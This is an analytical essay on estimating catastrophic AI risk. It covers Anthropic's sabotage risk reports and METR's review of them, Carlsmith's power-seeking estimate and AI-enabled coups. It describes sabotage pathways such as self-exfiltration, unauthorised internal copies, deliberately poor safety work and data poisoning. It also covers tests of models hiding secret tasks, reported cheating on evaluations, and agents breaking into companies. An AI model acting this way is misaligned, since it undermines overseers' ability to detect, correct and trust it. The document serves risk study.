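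A coup carried out with AI differs from an AI takeover because the goal belongs to a person. The AI might be fully aligned with whoever gives it orders, so solving that part of alignment would make it a more dependable tool for a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover as a separate challenge from AI takeover. The warning signs would also differ, since a model that obeyed a president's unlawful orders would pass a test for disobedience.

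Some safety measures reduce one risk but increase another. Restricting a model's hacking abilities to a small group of approved testers, as OpenAI did with Astra, keeps them away from criminals but also brings the world closer to a few people having exclusive access to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies and governments give several independent bodies access to powerful systems and audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. But a system that can refuse an unlawful order needs some ability to judge what the law is, and a government that relies on that judgement has given the system a little more authority.

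Coup leaders would face the same problem of dependence on AI as everyone else. A ruler who had replaced his generals and officials with AI systems would have few people left to tell him whether the systems were still doing what he wanted. He could start with complete control and, after some years of accepting the systems' advice, have little more say than the citizens he rules.

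## From capability profile to risk estimate

How likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe depends on its abilities and access, but also on whether it would try to do something harmful and whether anyone would stop it. Anthropic weighed all of these factors for its models in four reports between October 2025 and August 2026. It called the risk from misaligned models "very low" in the first three and "low" in the fourth.

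The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the model Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky was one of its four main authors. The report defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, which excludes people deliberately using AI to do harm. This definition is somewhat broader than loss of control, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues expect would come about through acts of sabotage.

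### Eight pathways

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described eight ways in which a model could commit sabotage. None is a catastrophe in itself, but each could make one more likely, for example by giving people false confidence in a safety measure. Anthropic also rated how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex its most difficult actions would be:

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity |
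|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work on purpose across many safety research tasks | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Hiding security flaws in code for later misaligned models to use | Low | High |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying its weights to an outside computer and operating from there | Low | High |
| Running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company for a long time | Moderate | High |
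| Sabotaging research at other leading AI developers | Varied | Varied |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate |

The first six take place inside Anthropic. The company expects much of the risk to arise there because its staff are likely to be the first to give its models powerful access, and large amounts of computing power are available there.

The two ratings call for different evidence. If a pathway requires very complex actions, tests showing that the model does badly on long, difficult tasks are reassuring. If it requires frequent misbehaviour, the model would need a motive that lasted from one task to the next, so tests that find no lasting motive are more useful. Limits on the model's ability offer little protection against the first pathway, deliberately poor work, because it takes no special skill.

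A model's access affects the risk separately from its capabilities. The pilot treated sabotage of government decisions as unlikely partly because governments are slow to adopt new technology. That reason would no longer apply if governments began to rely on the model, even if the model stayed the same.

### What the models could not do

The pilot's low rating depended on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

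- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially ones that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when people told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

As evidence for the first claim, Anthropic (2025) noted that the model still made mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic and had tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. The evidence for the second claim came from a test in which researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. When it could reason in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task.

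These weaknesses were reassuring because they made it harder for the model to carry out a complicated plan. They also made a clean record stronger evidence of good goals, since a clumsy model with bad intentions would probably have shown visible signs of them. That evidence becomes much weaker as models get better at hiding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model would leave visible signs 95% of the time, and that an aligned model never would. If testers find no signs, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%. If a more skilful misaligned model would leave signs only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 8%.

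The pilot also soon went out of date. It states that it would no longer clearly apply to a model whose reasoning had improved by about three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. When Anthropic published it in October, it did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out the month before.

By February Anthropic could cite fewer weaknesses in its models. It described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In the report, Anthropic claimed that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also made two claims about the model's abilities: that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that limits on its secret reasoning and long-term planning made ambitious sabotage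 very difficult.

The pilot report listed limits on ability as a moderate protection against both a model escaping and a model running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. February's summary of the pathways no longer listed them as a moderate or strong protection against either. In the pilot, Anthropic also estimated that a model doing deliberately poor work would probably no more than triple the time needed for a safety experiment, and by February it had changed this to quadruple. The overall risk rating was still very low but not negligible, so the conclusion depended more on the evidence about goals.

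Opus 4.6 was still fairly bad at secrecy. In a newer version of the secret-task test, it completed the task unnoticed in 18% of runs. At that rate, it would succeed in three independent attempts in a row less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic found the improvement over earlier models concerning.

### Long plans and single actions

The pilot was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, such as operating secretly for months, because a model would have to get many things right to cause them. It was less reassuring about harms that could come from a single action, such as leaking a document the model already had open.

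AISI's simulated attack on a company has 32 steps. If a plan of that length has independent steps, a model with a 95% chance of succeeding at each step completes the plan 19% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it completes the plan 72% of the time.

Steps in a real plan aren't independent, and this can make the calculation wrong in either direction. In an extreme case, a model might handle 95% of computer networks perfectly and fail at every step on the rest. Its average success rate per step would still be 95%, but it would complete 95% of its plans instead of the 19% calculated for independent steps. One hard step can also be the main reason a plan fails. If 31 steps each have a 99.9% chance of success and the last has only a 20% chance, the model again finishes about 19% of the time. A human accomplice who could do the last step would raise that to about 97%. Agents can sometimes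 correct their mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always end the plan.

Retrying can make up for a low success rate, but it is just as unrealistic to assume that a model that has to stay hidden can retry without risk. Suppose a plan works 19% of the time, but each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the model, and exposure ends the attempts. Even with no other limit on attempts, the model would have only about a 32% chance of ever succeeding. Anthropic relies on this effect, because a few clear cases of sabotage could lead it to withdraw or heavily modify the model. The effect is much weaker for a system that nobody is watching, or one that can move elsewhere after it fails.

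None of this helps much against harms that take only a single action. The pilot's ninth pathway, in which a model leaks Anthropic's confidential information onto the internet, requires neither frequent misbehaviour nor much skill. Anthropic tested Opus 4 in 11 scenarios where it found documents that seemed to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and ran each scenario ten times. Opus 4 never leaked the documents. But if its true leak rate were one in 1,000, 110 independent runs would still have about a 90% chance of showing no leaks, and 10,000 similar situations would produce about ten.

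Anthropic considered leaks the hardest pathway to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophe. That combination depends on what the model could access. A leak would mainly damage the company, while an agent able to delete a hospital's records and their backups could do terrible harm in one action. Limiting a model's access usually protects against such harms better than hoping it makes a mistake.

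### METR's objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR saw the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but required only a change to the wording of one minor issue.

One of METR's two main objections was that Anthropic had shown too little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It thought tests could still establish an upper limit on what current models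 can do, and recommended developing more rigorous ones. Anthropic itself had called the evidence against a higher capability rating more tenuous than for any previous model.

The other objection was about goals. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial situations, and METR expected that the model could recognise them and might then behave differently. METR was also concerned about known misbehaviour. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two in exactly the same way. Cheating at a programming task is much less serious than planning a catastrophe, but METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed other misbehaviour, some of it more severe.

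METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the tests. It agreed that the model's secret reasoning and planning were limited, but found significant weaknesses in the argument for that too. It also only "mostly" agreed that three of the pathways carried little risk: deliberately poor safety research, corrupted training data and distorted government decisions. None of these requires highly complex actions, so the case that they carry little risk depends heavily on the tests of the model's goals.

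A conclusion can be right even if several of the arguments for it are weak. For example, three safeguards that each have a 20% chance of failing will all fail less than 1% of the time if their failures are independent. But Anthropic's arguments aren't independent, because a model that was much better at deception than it seemed could both defeat the tests of its goals and be harder to stop.

METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model, or when it uses a model only internally.

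### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's ratings changed as its models became more capable:

| Report | Main model assessed | Pathways | Risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
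| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) shows how risk can rise even when a model seems better behaved. It describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best aligned model the company had released. But the model was also much more capable, especially at software and hacking, and Anthropic's staff let it work more autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out any of the six pathways solely by limiting the model's access.

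Anthropic split its risk estimate into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a new model makes half as many attempts as the old one but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by 50%. The company also gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models, because ability had jumped more than it did between previous releases.

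The April report gave a higher rating than the February one even though it covered fewer kinds of harm. It excluded honest mistakes, which the February report had covered in high-stakes situations. It also left out the two pathways that take place outside Anthropic, because only selected customers could use Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised the report to clarify that some passages concerned only future risks from failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

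In June Anthropic still rated the risk from its next model, Mythos 5, as very low. The summary in the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026) originally read "low", but the company corrected this to match the rest of the document.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Such incidents are evidence about both halves of the estimate, since the models attempted something that people had not authorised and succeeded against real companies.

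The August report also made the estimate more systematic. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considered how likely it was to exist, how much harm it would be expected to cause and how likely safeguards were to fail. Anthropic rated misbehaviour that researchers had already seen as likely to exist but low in expected harm. It rated severe misalignment affecting nearly everything a model did as very unlikely to exist, but was only somewhat confident that it could prevent the harm if it did exist. The argument still depended on the claim that models were unlikely to be very good at secretly evading oversight.

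The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming but thought the company's report was moderately good news overall. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His judgement assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst mistakes.

It is hard to tell how much the risk rose, because "very low" and "low" have no numbers attached. It could have risen tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, or only slightly, from 0.9% to 1.1%, if the boundary between the ratings lay in that range. In the pilot, Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason not to publish a falsely precise number, but without one the rating is hard to compare with estimates of other risks or to prove wrong.

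### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did put a number on the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or in some other permanent way. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

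| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
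| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the product takes fairly modest changes. If the first five probabilities rose to 74%, 92%, 46%, 74% and 46%, the result would be about 10%.

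The capability profile is relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. They don't have to be superhuman at everything, so a system with a jagged profile could qualify.

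Ability and access both matter again in the fourth and fifth premises. To cause $1 trillion of damage, a system has to reach something valuable, and to disempower humanity, it has to overcome the people trying to stop it. The result of a hacking test may therefore change several of the probabilities, but it is little evidence about the third premise, which concerns how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals.

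If the relevant systems already existed, the first premise would be certain and the product would rise to about 8%. But it would be a mistake to change only the first premise, because if the systems arrived decades earlier than expected, people would have had less time to learn how to make them safe. That is a reason to raise the probability of the third premise as well.

### Is it right to multiply them?

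Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is mathematically valid, because each probability assumes that the previous premises are true. The usual objection is that people may judge each premise roughly as it looks today, and fail to imagine how different the world would be if all the earlier ones had come true.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Someone who assigns every premise the average, 60%, will calculate a risk of 0.6^6, or about 5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is about 27%. Each premise that comes true is evidence that control is hard, so later premises should get higher probabilities than earlier ones.

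Dividing an argument into many steps can also lower the final probability because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%. Splitting the same six into 20 smaller premises, again at 90% each, would give 12%.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises were false. People could permanently hand over control to AI systems that never seek power, or a dictator could use obedient ones to take over. His figure covers one route to disaster, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

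These objections mostly suggest that 5% was too low, but the individual probabilities could also be too high. The fifth premise requires AI systems to defeat a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage and has good reason to fight back. Nobody has observed anything like this, so 40% is an informed guess. The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree. Of two people who both accept 5%, one might think dangerous systems are unlikely to exist, while the other might think people would probably stop them.

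### Grading the evidence

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to a loss of control, including persuasion and replication. They rated how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible".

That verdict describes how strongly the studies support a claim, not how probable the claim is. A danger can be large even when the evidence for it is poor. If researchers repeated a weak experiment with a more realistic set-up and got the same result, the evidence would be stronger, but the systems would be no more dangerous. So it would be wrong to translate "weakly plausible" into, say, 5% and compare it with Carlsmith's estimate.

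There are also few studies for the number of properties they cover, and the two on replication conflict, so one good new experiment could change a rating.

The review came out a year after the pilot but covers systems only up to mid-2025, so its evidence is about as old as the pilot's. Because it leaves out Mythos Preview's results in simulated attacks and the break-ins of 2026, it can't show whether Anthropic was right to raise its rating that August.

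### What the assessors disagree about

The assessors broadly agreed about what models could do in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time could not cause an active loss of control. Anthropic and METR reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 within about a month. They disagreed mainly about how close the models were to being able to cause one, and METR doubted that a staff survey could answer that.

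That agreement is now less informative, because both the international assessment and the report on Opus 4.6 came before Mythos Preview. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued that policymakers should consider loss of control, as well as misuse, from the new model. This is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same month, since a risk can deserve more attention while it is still small.

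The assessors considered different kinds of access. Anthropic mainly asked what its models could do inside the company. It believed the risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices, but that condition excludes developers with much weaker safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers general-purpose AI from any developer, and Carlsmith covers any system that people might deploy before 2070. Both therefore include an agent running on a criminal's own computers, which Anthropic's sabotage estimate leaves out.

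Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic and Carlsmith comes from the different periods they cover. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, it would be about 0.1% a year, which many people would call very low. But most of the risk would come later, when systems are more capable. Someone could therefore accept both Carlsmith's estimate and Anthropic's rating of a model from early 2026.

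There is a deeper disagreement about goals. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its training would produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. METR accepted this about Opus 4.6, but had much less confidence in the tests meant to confirm it. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance to his third premise, that it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do. These judgements are hard to compare because Anthropic and METR were discussing a model that people could examine, while Carlsmith was discussing systems that did not exist yet.

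The standard of proof also differs. Uuk and colleagues asked how well research supports the idea that AI could cause a loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets research priorities, which requires less certainty because a danger can be worth studying years before any system could cause it. Anthropic had to decide whether it was safe enough to keep using its models, so it needed evidence that they were not dangerous.

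Weak evidence can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether danger or safety has to be proven. A government that won't act until someone proves the danger could treat "weakly plausible" as a reason to wait. If it instead required companies to prove that their models were safe, a handful of studies with low validity would not be enough to approve any of them. Better tests of ability would narrow the gap between these decisions, but the government would still have to decide who should bear the risk while researchers carry out the tests.
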